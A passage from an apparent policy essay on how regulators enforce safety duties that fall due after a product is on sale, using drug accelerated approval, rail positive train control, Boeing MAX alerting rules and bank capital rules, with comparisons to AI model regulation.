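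### Ordinary and accelerated approval

For ordinary approval, a company must first complete trials that give substantial evidence that its drug works, and the drug's benefits must appear to outweigh its known risks. The most direct evidence is a clinical endpoint, which measures how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that the FDA also accepts some indirect measures that researchers have validated. For example, a company can show that its drug lowers LDL cholesterol, because good evidence shows that lowering it reduces the risk of heart disease.

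Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug using a surrogate endpoint backed by less evidence than ordinary approval requires. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for a benefit the patient would notice. The FDA has to judge only that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The agency created this route during the AIDS crisis and limits it to serious illnesses with few good treatments.

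A surrogate can mislead because a drug may shrink a tumour without lengthening the patient's life. A surrogate also measures only the hoped-for effect, not harm from side effects. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it appeared to delay the disease's progression. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival gain to deaths caused by the treatment.

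### How often companies finished the trial

In 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the FDA's records and counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021 (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Four of those 35 had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

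These figures give only a rough idea of compliance. The other 69 applications with incomplete trials had not passed their planned dates, so it was too early to know whether those trials would finish on time. The 35 that had passed their dates were about an eighth of all approvals, but that count covers only incomplete trials, so it leaves out those that finished late.

The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. That averages about $250 million a year for each drug, not counting spending by private insurers and patients. A company that suspected its drug did not work had the most to gain from a slow trial, since a clear negative result could end those sales.

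Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed cancer drugs for much longer. They identified every cancer indication (an approved use of a drug) granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and checked its status in August 2024.

| Outcome | Indications | Share of 167 | Median time from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
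| Converted to ordinary approval | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% | 3.8 years |
| Still awaiting an outcome | 34 | 20% | |

Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because the promised confirmatory data were never produced. Patients had been taking those drugs for years by then.

Conversion does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports on a study of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA converted 63 per cent of them, but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years. One reason is that a confirmatory trial may measure a surrogate, so a company can meet its duty in full without showing that patients benefit.

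Drugs with slow confirming trials also tend to be weaker. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among the 102 converted indications, the most beneficial drugs were usually the quickest to win ordinary approval. Some of this has an innocent explanation, because a large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients than a small one. But the pattern gives regulators and doctors a reason to treat a late trial as a warning about the drug.

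### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one baby too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial in which women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and reported in 2019. The drug did not make the babies healthier. It did not reduce premature births either, which undermined the evidence behind the original approval. Makena stayed on sale for about four more years. Most of the dates below come from *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), by the FDA official who ran the hearing.

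| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena | |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial fails | About 8 years |
| 5 October 2020 | FDA staff propose withdrawal | More than 9 months |
| 14 October 2020 | The company requests a hearing | 9 days |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 10 months |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place | 14 months |
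| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws its approval | Nearly 6 months |

Failure to verify the benefit was already a legal ground for withdrawal, and at the hearing the company, Covis, agreed that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies. The outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that it had not. They also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective at preventing premature birth.

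Covis instead argued that the first trial deserved more weight. The second had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and Covis said that trial was too small to detect an effect in such a group. The company also proposed a new analysis of the results, which suggested that women with a worse recent history benefited more. FDA staff applied that analysis to a similar group in the first trial and did not get the same result.

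The Makena trial may have recruited abroad because of a common problem with follow-up trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that patients become less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without one. If that was the reason, early approval contributed to the foreign recruitment that Covis later used to question the result.

### Why removal took so long

The company caused little of the delay directly. FDA staff took most of a year or more to propose the withdrawal. Covis and the firm it had bought asked for a hearing within days and submitted their evidence within two months, including a 30-day extension. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing. The acting commissioner had to step aside because she had worked on the case. Witten spent much of the next year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions for the advisers and finding experts both sides could accept.

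Each of these steps has a reasonable purpose, since a regulator should have to hear from a product's owner before taking it off the market. But careful procedure favours the public only before approval, when the drug can't be sold until the FDA decides. After approval it favours the seller, because the drug stays on the market while the FDA considers withdrawing it.

The withdrawal covered Makena and eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). These were the only approved treatments for their purpose, which made it harder to tell women and their doctors to stop using them. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that some doctors might go on using their existing stock, and that pharmacies could still prepare the active ingredient under certain conditions.

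Fortune (2023) reported that before Makena, the FDA had never formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market, because other makers had withdrawn theirs when the agency made its intentions clear. The FDA had overruled Avastin's maker in 2011, but it withdrew only the drug's breast cancer approval, and Avastin stayed on sale for other uses. That dispute took 11 months from the FDA's proposal to the withdrawal, compared with 30 months for Makena.

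### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on 29 December 2022. The most important change lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, or by a set time afterwards, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) explains. The FDA can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, twice as often as before. The Act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals, but this did not apply to Makena, whose case had already begun.

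In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance explaining when it considers a confirming trial "underway". The trial must have a completion date that a diligent company could meet, the company must show enough progress to meet that date, and patient enrollment must have begun. A company that wants an exemption must justify it.

The reform requires the company to start the trial before approval and finish it afterward. This is a clever split because starting a trial delays patients' access to the drug much less than completing one, yet it removes the easiest forms of delay, such as arguing over the design or failing to recruit anyone. The company also enrols patients before they can get the drug outside the trial.

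The FDA has discretion over whether to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. Its *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) quotes the statute as saying that the agency "may require, as appropriate" such a trial. A future FDA could legally choose to use this power only rarely.

### Evidence on the reform since 2023

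The clearest effect came in March 2024, when the FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. Regeneron (2024) said the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials, and the FDA had raised no problem with the drug's effectiveness, safety or manufacture. BioCentury's *First complete response letter for lack of confirmatory trial enrollment* describes this as the first use of the new power.

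Eleven months later, Regeneron (2025) announced that it had met the FDA's enrolment target for one of the two lymphomas and that the agency had accepted a new application. The company could not sell the drug in the United States until it recruited the patients, so it bore the cost of the delay, and nobody had to detect a violation or prove one at a hearing.

Other companies seem to have started their trials in time. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* found that ten of the 11 new medicines given accelerated approval in 2023, all but a vaccine for a tropical disease, had confirmatory trials under way or finished. The same was true of 75 per cent of the 133 older cancer approvals that had reached an outcome in the study by Tibau and colleagues. The two groups are not strictly comparable, and the law was only days old when 2023 began, so companies must have planned many of the trials for that year's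 medicines before it passed.

Starting the confirming trial early appears to speed up withdrawal. For the cancer drugs that the FDA eventually withdrew, Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years on the market if the trial was under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. The comparison rests on only 31 withdrawals, and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways.

The FDA has used the faster withdrawal procedure in one contested case. Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, left the market seven months after the FDA proposed removing it. That is much shorter than the 30 months for Makena, but only four months shorter than the 11 months for Avastin under the old rules.

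The law also cannot explain all of the general improvement. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer approvals from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to conversion to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Most of the second period came before the law. Recent approvals have also had less time to become very late, so the later figures could worsen as more cases are resolved. The FDA had already begun withdrawing more cancer approvals in 2021, after public criticism.

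Some confirming trials still miss their deadlines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which tracks withdrawals to August 2025, found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still under verification had passed the time limit for their trials. Many of the 18 are probably older approvals, so the figure is weak evidence about drugs approved under the new rules.

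A trial that is under way may also stop for lack of money. In August 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Replimune's melanoma treatment, Tudriqev. According to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives*, full survival results are due in 2030, but the company expected its cash to last only into early 2027. Sales and new investment may well pay for the rest of the trial, but the FDA has let the company sell the drug based on a trial that it cannot yet afford to finish.

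The reform also leaves the FDA free to keep a drug on sale after a failed trial. The drug company Sarepta sells two treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, under accelerated approvals from 2019 and 2021. In November 2025 it reported that neither had improved patients' movement significantly more than a placebo. Sarepta then applied for full approval, adding evidence from patients outside the trial. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that the FDA has accepted the applications and should decide by 28 February 2027. One group of analysts thought a change of leadership at the agency might help the company.

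Finally, the FDA can avoid the follow-up duty by granting ordinary approval on a surrogate endpoint. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter used the accelerated route, and many of the others were ordinary approvals based on surrogates. The researchers object that this removes the "safety net" of a required confirmatory trial. They do not show that the 2022 reform caused the pattern, which began long before it. But a stricter duty gives companies more reason to seek a route without it. Similarly, a capability threshold that triggers burdensome obligations gives an AI developer a reason to find that its model falls short of the threshold.

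### What patients gained from early access

Accelerated approval brought some very good drugs to patients years sooner, including early HIV treatments and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years earlier.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the total years of life gained by people on Medicare, which mainly covers Americans over 65. They estimated how many patients received a drug for each of 90 cancer indications during the period of early access, then used trial results to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the existing treatment. About 179,000 people gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

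Three approvals, for two kinds of cancer, produced 68 per cent of the years of life gained. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that lengthened life, and 17 per cent received a drug for a use whose approval the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

Drugs can have benefits other than longer survival, and evidence of benefit can come from outside trials. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied had better results in ordinary care than existing treatments. Most of the team worked for Genentech, which makes Avastin, and patients in ordinary care may differ in ways that affect their results.

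The defence is still strong, because making every company wait would have cost lives too. How strong it is depends partly on how fast the regulator removes the failures. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of working. If it works, patients gain *g* each month, and if it does not, they lose *h*. The confirmatory trial takes *C* months, and removing a failed drug takes another *W*. Early approval does more good than harm on average if

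*pgC* > (1 − *p*)*h*(*C* + *W*).

Makena's trial took about eight years and its removal about four, so *W* was half of *C*. If a useless drug does half as much harm each month as a good one does good, early approval is worthwhile only when the drug has at least a 43 per cent chance of working. With immediate removal, a 33 per cent chance would be enough. A regulator that can withdraw drugs quickly can therefore justify approving more of them early.

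### How far the comparison with AI models holds

AI developers also sell products while the evidence about them is incomplete, and they produce most of that evidence themselves. Their safety tests work much like surrogate endpoints. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, a rate that should predict how many attackers will fail, but nobody has validated the connection. Accelerated approval is in one respect stricter than any AI law in force, because the FDA must agree that the early evidence is good enough before the company can sell the drug.

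The 2022 reform suggests an improvement to follow-up duties for AI. A law that requires an audit within a year of release could also require the developer to have hired the auditor and given it access before release. An official could check this quickly, and a developer that had not done it would lose revenue each week its release was delayed, as Regeneron did. The recruiting problem does not arise with AI, because releasing a model makes it easier to gather evidence about how people use it.

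The comparison fails because a confirmatory trial could not reliably measure the risk of catastrophic misuse. Makena's trial could give a clear answer because premature birth is common. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so a model can be far too dangerous and still cause no disaster during a trial. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the unsafe model carried a yearly risk of about 1 in 400, 24 times the limit. A three-year trial of that model would have a better than 99 per cent chance of ending without an attack, as would a trial of a safe model.

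A developer may also replace an AI model within months, before a three-year trial could finish, and results for one version may not apply to the next, as OpenAI found with Astra's planned successor. A follow-up duty for AI would have to cover a developer's whole series of models, or each new release would make the unfinished study irrelevant.

The risks of drugs and AI models also fall on different people. A patient with a serious illness takes an unproven drug hoping to benefit, and has every reason to stop if it does not work. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that doctors prescribed certain cancer drugs less after failed confirmatory trials, even though they could still get them. Publishing the bad results helped reduce use without the regulator having to block access. An AI company's customers have much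 less reason to give up a useful model when the danger is that someone else might use it to attack strangers, so publishing bad results is likely to reduce use less.

Removing an AI model from use could be much easier than withdrawing a drug, or it could be impossible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone in a day, though customers who depend on it would object, as Makena's users did. But a downloaded model keeps working as long as someone has a computer to run it, whereas the last doses of Makena would eventually expire.

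## Missed safety deadlines in rail and aviation

Withdrawing a drug affects one company and its patients, but enforcing a safety deadline against a transport network can stop trains that whole cities depend on. Congress faced this problem in 2015, when most American railways were about to miss a deadline for automatic braking, and it postponed the deadline two months before it fell due. It faced a milder version in 2022, when two new Boeing aircraft had not won approval before a rule on cockpit alerts took effect, and it exempted them two days after the rule began.

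### The 2008 mandate for positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train automatically when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive exchanges data by radio with equipment beside the track and with a central office. US law requires the system to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a section of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It does not prevent accidents at road crossings or the deaths of trespassers, who make up the largest group of people killed on American railways.

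The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first recommended automatic train control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The crash killed four people and injured 43, according to KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. Congress did not require the technology for another 39 years. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth neighbourhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law the next month, gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install the technology, known as positive train control (PTC), on main lines that carried passengers or any amount of cargo that is poisonous to inhale. *Trains* reports that James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, blamed the delay on a "tombstone mentality".

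The NTSB eventually counted 154 accidents that PTC would have prevented, from Darien to one in Ohio in 2019. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883. An NTSB text from September 2018, reposted by the blog Metroforensics (2018), lists 22 accidents, 29 deaths and more than 500 injuries in the period after Congress passed the mandate.

At least eight of those 29 people, and probably twelve, died before the original deadline. Eight people died when an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015. SMART, a rail union, quotes an NTSB official as saying that PTC would "more than likely" have prevented a 2013 derailment near New York that killed four. These deaths happened within the seven years that Congress first allowed, so the later extensions did not cause them.

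### Why most railways were late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Positive Train Control* (2013) that most railways already expected to miss the deadline. It interviewed 29 railways for *Positive Train Control* (2015). Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, three could not give a date, five expected to be ready on their own tracks in time, and one had an exemption.

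Much of the delay was technical. A PTC system has more than 20 major components, and suppliers had to develop many of them from scratch. The central-office server that the largest railways needed was still in final testing in 2015. Only two companies made such servers, and one small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a larger railway intervened. Railways also run trains on each other's tracks, so each railway's system had to work with those of the others, and one of the largest railways had 260 others using its lines.

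The government caused some of the delay too. In 2013, federal officials stopped the railways from putting up radio poles because the railways had installed about 10,000 without the required environmental and historical reviews. The railways say this delayed them by at least a year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had 13 technical staff working on PTC. A railway's safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages, and the agency took about seven months to review the first one.

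The FRA also did little to detect slow progress. Every railway had submitted an installation plan by 2010, and the agency could fine those that did not follow their plans. But it relied on annual reports that it acknowledged lacked the detail it needed to monitor progress. In May 2015, seven months before the deadline, it set up a task force to collect better data.

Lack of money was a serious obstacle for many commuter and small freight railways, some of which had to choose between PTC and repairing bridges. None of the largest freight railways told GAO that funding was an obstacle. Union Pacific expected to have spent $2 billion on PTC by the end of 2015 and had about 1,000 people working on it. The evidence doesn't suggest that the big railways simply ignored the law and waited for Congress to give in.

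### The threat to halt service in 2015

Lawmakers began trying to extend the deadline earlier in 2015, but METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reports that the effort stalled after the Philadelphia crash. In September the railways increased the pressure on Congress. Union Pacific told customers in its *Positive Train Control Update* (2015) that it would miss the deadline and, unless Congress acted, planned to stop carrying cargo that is toxic to inhale. Agri-Pulse reports that the head of BNSF, another of the largest freight railways, wrote that the company had serious questions about operating "in knowing violation" of the law.

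Progressive Railroading reported that several of the largest freight railways also proposed to stop commuter trains on any of their lines that needed PTC. Some commuter railways expected to shut down completely. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates rail service, gave the railways legal support. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2015), it said that their duty to carry freight "is not absolute" and that they could suspend service for reasons including safety.

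John Thune, chair of the responsible Senate committee, told colleagues that without an extension the railways would have to shut down or break the law. The House took up a bill on 23 October, and the extension became law on 29 October.

The FRA's published enforcement policy relied mainly on fines, which would have started on 1 January 2016, and no regulator had threatened to stop the trains. The fine for wilfully failing to finish a section of track, for example, was $25,000. A thousand such fines would have cost Union Pacific $25 million, little more than 1 per cent of what it was spending on PTC. Daily fines could have added up to far more, and the railways also worried about liability if an unprotected train crashed after the deadline. These risks made them unwilling to break the law openly, and they used that unwillingness to put pressure on Congress.

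### How public reliance weakens a deadline

A short calculation shows why Congress was likely to give way. Suppose running trains without PTC causes expected harm of *d* a month, halting them costs the public *K* a month, and the installation needs *m* more months. Stopping the trains until the work is done makes sense only if

*dm* > *Km*, which is the same as *d* > *K*.

Congress faces the same choice whether a railway is a month late or five years late, so a longer delay does not make a shutdown any more attractive.

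The 29 deaths in the decade after the mandate average about one every four months. If each death counts as an illustrative $10 million loss, *d* is about $2.4 million a month. Including injuries and damage might multiply that several times, and a large leak of poisonous gas could be much worse than anything in the record. But halting freight and commuter trains across much of the country would still have cost far more.

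The railways could have foreseen in 2008 that Congress would not want to enforce the deadline when it arrived, and such a deadline puts much less pressure on companies in the years before. The pressure is weakest when every company is late, because stopping all the large railways would be a national emergency, while stopping one small railway is a local nuisance. Each company is therefore safer from enforcement if its rivals are behind as well. One large railway and the industry's trade association told GAO that an early finisher could be at a disadvantage if extensions were granted case by case, because faults in its newly installed system could reduce the number of trains it could run.

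AI developers could benefit from the same reluctance if a safety duty fell due after release. The unsafe model in the earlier biological attack example caused an expected loss of $243 million a year, or about $20 million a month. If it earned $500 million a month, and its customers valued it at least that much, an official comparing *d* with *K* would leave it running. But if customers could switch to a safer model within days, *K* would fall to the cost of switching. Rail passengers and shippers had no substitute on that scale. An AI regulator could therefore enforce a deadline most easily against one developer whose rivals had complied, and would find it hardest when all of them were late.

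### The two extensions and completion

The 2015 act moved the deadline to 31 December 2018, with up to two more years for railways that could show enough progress. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* describes where the railways stood at the end of 2018.

| Date | Railways ready | Required route miles in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2015, the original deadline | 5 of the 29 in GAO's survey (17%) expected to be ready on their own tracks | No comparable figure |
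| 31 December 2018, the extended deadline | 4 of 41 (10%) | 71% |
| 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline | 41 of 41 | 100% |

The two measures for 2018 differ so much because a railway counted as ready only when every train on its required lines used PTC, including other companies' trains. The largest freight railways had PTC running on most of their track but were waiting for some of the companies that shared their track to adopt it.

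Two of the five railways that had expected to meet the 2015 deadline, Caltrain in California and SEPTA in Philadelphia, were still asking for more time late in 2018. Their forecasts may have been too optimistic, or they may have slowed down after Congress extended the deadline. Caltrain had warned GAO that it also depended on other railways to equip some of the track it used.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced full compliance on 57,536 route miles, about 15 per cent fewer than the 68,000 that GAO had reported in 2015. Several railways had applied to remove lines from the mandate because those lines no longer carried the poisonous cargo, and the FRA also approved exceptions for some lines with light traffic. Where a railway really stopped sending toxic gas along a line, that removed one of the dangers, but the NTSB warned in 2018 that passengers on some exempt Amtrak routes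 would have less protection.

### What got the railways to finish

The railways' success limits the argument about credibility. The NTSB had recommended automatic train control for 39 years without getting it adopted nationally, but the railways installed it within twelve years of the mandate. They did much of the work before Congress moved the deadline. Freight railways had fully or partly equipped 2,623 locomotives by 2011 and 13,110 by the end of 2014, more than half of those that needed it. The original deadline made the railways start the work, even though they didn't finish on time.

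The final deadline was also easier to meet. Most of the railways in GAO's 2015 survey had expected to finish between 2016 and 2020, and several said an extension would not change their plans. The 2020 limit roughly matched the slower end of their estimates, so meeting it is weak evidence that Congress had found a way to make companies move faster than they wanted to.

Interim milestones probably helped more than the date itself. To qualify for extra time after 2018, a railway had to have:

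- installed all its PTC hardware;
- acquired the radio frequencies it needed;
- trained staff wherever it was testing or using the system;
- begun approved trials or regular use, on most of its required network if it was Amtrak or one of the largest freight railways;
- adopted a schedule for finishing by the end of 2020 and certified in writing that it would comply.

The FRA had to grant an extension to any railway that met the conditions, as GAO notes, which left less room for lobbying. A railway that had not installed its hardware could no longer use testing problems elsewhere in the industry as an excuse. By the third quarter of 2018, freight railways had completed 94 per cent of their track segments, up from 20 per cent two years earlier. Passenger railways had gone from 13 to 77 per cent. The central-office software had also matured, so the conditions do not explain all of this progress.

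The milestones probably also made enforcement more credible. In 2015 Congress had to decide about nearly the whole industry at once. By late 2018, ISHN reports, the FRA classed only five railways as "at risk" because they had installed less than 95 per cent of their hardware. Penalising those five would have disrupted far fewer people than a national shutdown.

Better reporting showed which railways were behind. Railways had to file progress reports every quarter, and senior FRA officials met with all 41 railways early in 2018. The government also awarded more than $470 million in grants for PTC after 2017. The grants addressed the shortage of money that some commuter railways had described, which a fine would have made worse. Fines may have had some effect, but the amounts published in 2015 were too small to explain billions of dollars in spending.

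Milestones of this kind would suit AI laws whose deadlines lawmakers may later want to move. When the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties, it gave every company the extra time, prepared or not. A law could instead require a company to show by the original date that it had, for example, finished its risk assessment and trained its staff. Companies could do that even while the technical standards were unfinished.

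### The cockpit alerting deadline

A Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the Act barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from approving a new airliner design without a modern crew-alerting system. The system had to distinguish between warnings, cautions and advisories, and help pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

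The rule applied to designs that the FAA had not yet approved, including two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Boeing could keep its older alerting system on them only if it won approval before the rule began. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that Boeing had once expected approval for the MAX 7 by the end of 2022. The FAA had made its reviews stricter after the crashes, and Boeing still had technical problems to solve, so neither aircraft was ready in time.

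On 29 December 2022, Congress permanently exempted aircraft designs from the 2020 standard if their makers had applied for approval before 27 December 2020. The exemption was part of the same spending act that tightened accelerated approval for drugs. It meant that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would never have to meet the standard, which still applies to newer designs.

Neither aircraft was in service yet, so passengers did not depend on them. Refusing the exemption would mainly have hurt Boeing and the airlines that had ordered the aircraft. The case is therefore weaker evidence about public reliance than the railways' deadline, but it suggests that a company's plans and its customers' orders can be enough to defeat a safety rule before the public has used the product.

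The FAA's ordinary approval process was much harder to avoid. Boeing had its exemption by the end of 2022 but could not deliver a MAX 7 until the FAA approved the design on 3 August 2026. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October. By August, Boeing had built about 30 MAX 7s and nine MAX 10s that it could not deliver. The FAA (2026) says it required changes to the MAX 7's flight-control software, crew alerting and engine anti-ice system before approving the design. Boeing had a strong reason to finish the work because the approval requirement had no expiry date.

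### Retrofit duties due in 2027 and 2029

In return for the exemption, Congress required two safety improvements across the MAX family. One is an enhanced measuring system that protects against false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which an aircraft meets the oncoming air. The other lets pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the FAA may also accept equivalent changes, and Boeing has to pay for them.

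| | Original rule of 2020 | Replacement of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | New designs, including the MAX 7 and MAX 10 | Every 737 MAX, including those already flying |
| Safeguard | A complete modern alerting system | Two specific improvements, or equivalents |
| When it applies | Before approval, from 27 December 2022 | To newly built aircraft from October 2027 and to all MAX aircraft from October 2029 |

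The replacement covers far more aircraft but requires less of each. Its main drawback is delay, but it may well prevent more accidents than the original rule would have, because that rule did not apply to the MAX 8s and MAX 9s in service.

Congress made part of that delay open-ended by starting both periods when the FAA approved the MAX 10. If the agency had approved it at the end of 2022, airlines would have had to finish the retrofits by the end of 2025. They now have until October 2029, because problems with a new aircraft postponed improvements to old ones. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the retrofit duty would never have begun. Boeing probably did not delay the approval on purpose, since airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s by the time the FAA granted it. Congress could still have avoided the risk by adding a fixed date after which the duty would apply even without the approval. An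 AI law that required safeguards on existing models only after a regulator approved the developer's next one would also need a fixed date.

*FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 had the improvements as of October 2026 and that Boeing planned to introduce the new angle-of-attack system across the MAX family. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA committed to reviewing the designs for the other models, checking that Boeing gives airlines instructions in time, and monitoring the airlines' progress.

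The October 2027 deadline should be fairly easy to enforce. An aircraft that misses it cannot get its first airworthiness certificate, so Boeing loses a delivery, but airlines can keep flying the aircraft they already have. The deadline also stops the number of unmodified aircraft from growing. The FAA lets Boeing build up to 47 MAX aircraft a month, so it could build about 560 in the year before the rule applies. Any MAX 10s in that total will already comply.

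In October 2029, by contrast, the law will ban airlines from flying any MAX that lacks the improvements. If many aircraft still lack them by then, Congress will again have to choose between disrupting travel and postponing a safety deadline. Airlines are better placed than the railways were, because the FAA has already approved the equipment on one model and Boeing must pay for it. The FAA has to brief Congress on progress every quarter, but the statute sets no intermediate target for aircraft in service. Requiring each airline to modify half its MAX fleet by October 2028, for example, would reveal any shortage of parts or maintenance staff a year before the ban.

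## Bank rules that tighten with falling capital and growing size

American bank regulators measure each bank individually. One set of rules gets stricter as a bank's capital falls, and another gets stricter as the bank grows. This is closer to how a capability threshold works than the rail and aviation deadlines, which each applied to a whole industry at once. The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested the capital rules, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 tested the size rules.

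Capital is roughly what a bank would have left for its owners after paying everyone it owes, so losses come out of it first. If a bank fails without enough capital to cover its losses, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors, generally up to $250,000 each, from an insurance fund. Because the owners keep the gains from successful gambles while the fund covers part of the losses from failed ones, owners are most tempted to gamble when they have little capital left to lose.

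### Why Congress limited regulators' discretion

Many savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mainly made home loans, failed in the 1980s, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital requirements. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. The three federal regulators could choose among many enforcement measures, but all preferred to work with banks informally.

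GAO's *Bank Supervision* testimony added that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

Congress passed two provisions later that year. Section 38, known as prompt corrective action, requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Section 39 covers unsafe practices that GAO had wanted as tripwires, such as poor management and bad lending, but lets regulators decide whether to demand a plan for correcting them. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) notes that regulators made limited use of section 39.

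### The five capital categories

Prompt corrective action sorts banks by several ratios. The leverage ratio divides a bank's strongest capital, called tier 1, by its total assets. The risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so an ordinary business loan counts for more than a government bond. The table gives the ratios that applied during the financial crisis.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
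|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The FDIC can restrict deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must add a tougher measure, such as a forced sale of shares or a change of managers |
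| Critically undercapitalized | | | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity, roughly its tier 1 capital, is 2 per cent of its total assets or less. A bank must pass all three tests to be in either of the top two categories. For example, a bank with plenty of risk-based capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent is undercapitalized. Regulators can also move a bank down a category for unsafe conduct, after offering it a hearing.

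Suppose Cedar, an invented bank, has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital when its property loans start to go bad. For simplicity, its leverage ratio is always its weakest capital ratio, and all its capital counts as tangible equity.

| New losses | Assets left | Capital left | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $60 million | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| $12 million | $988 million | $48 million | 4.9% | Adequately capitalized |
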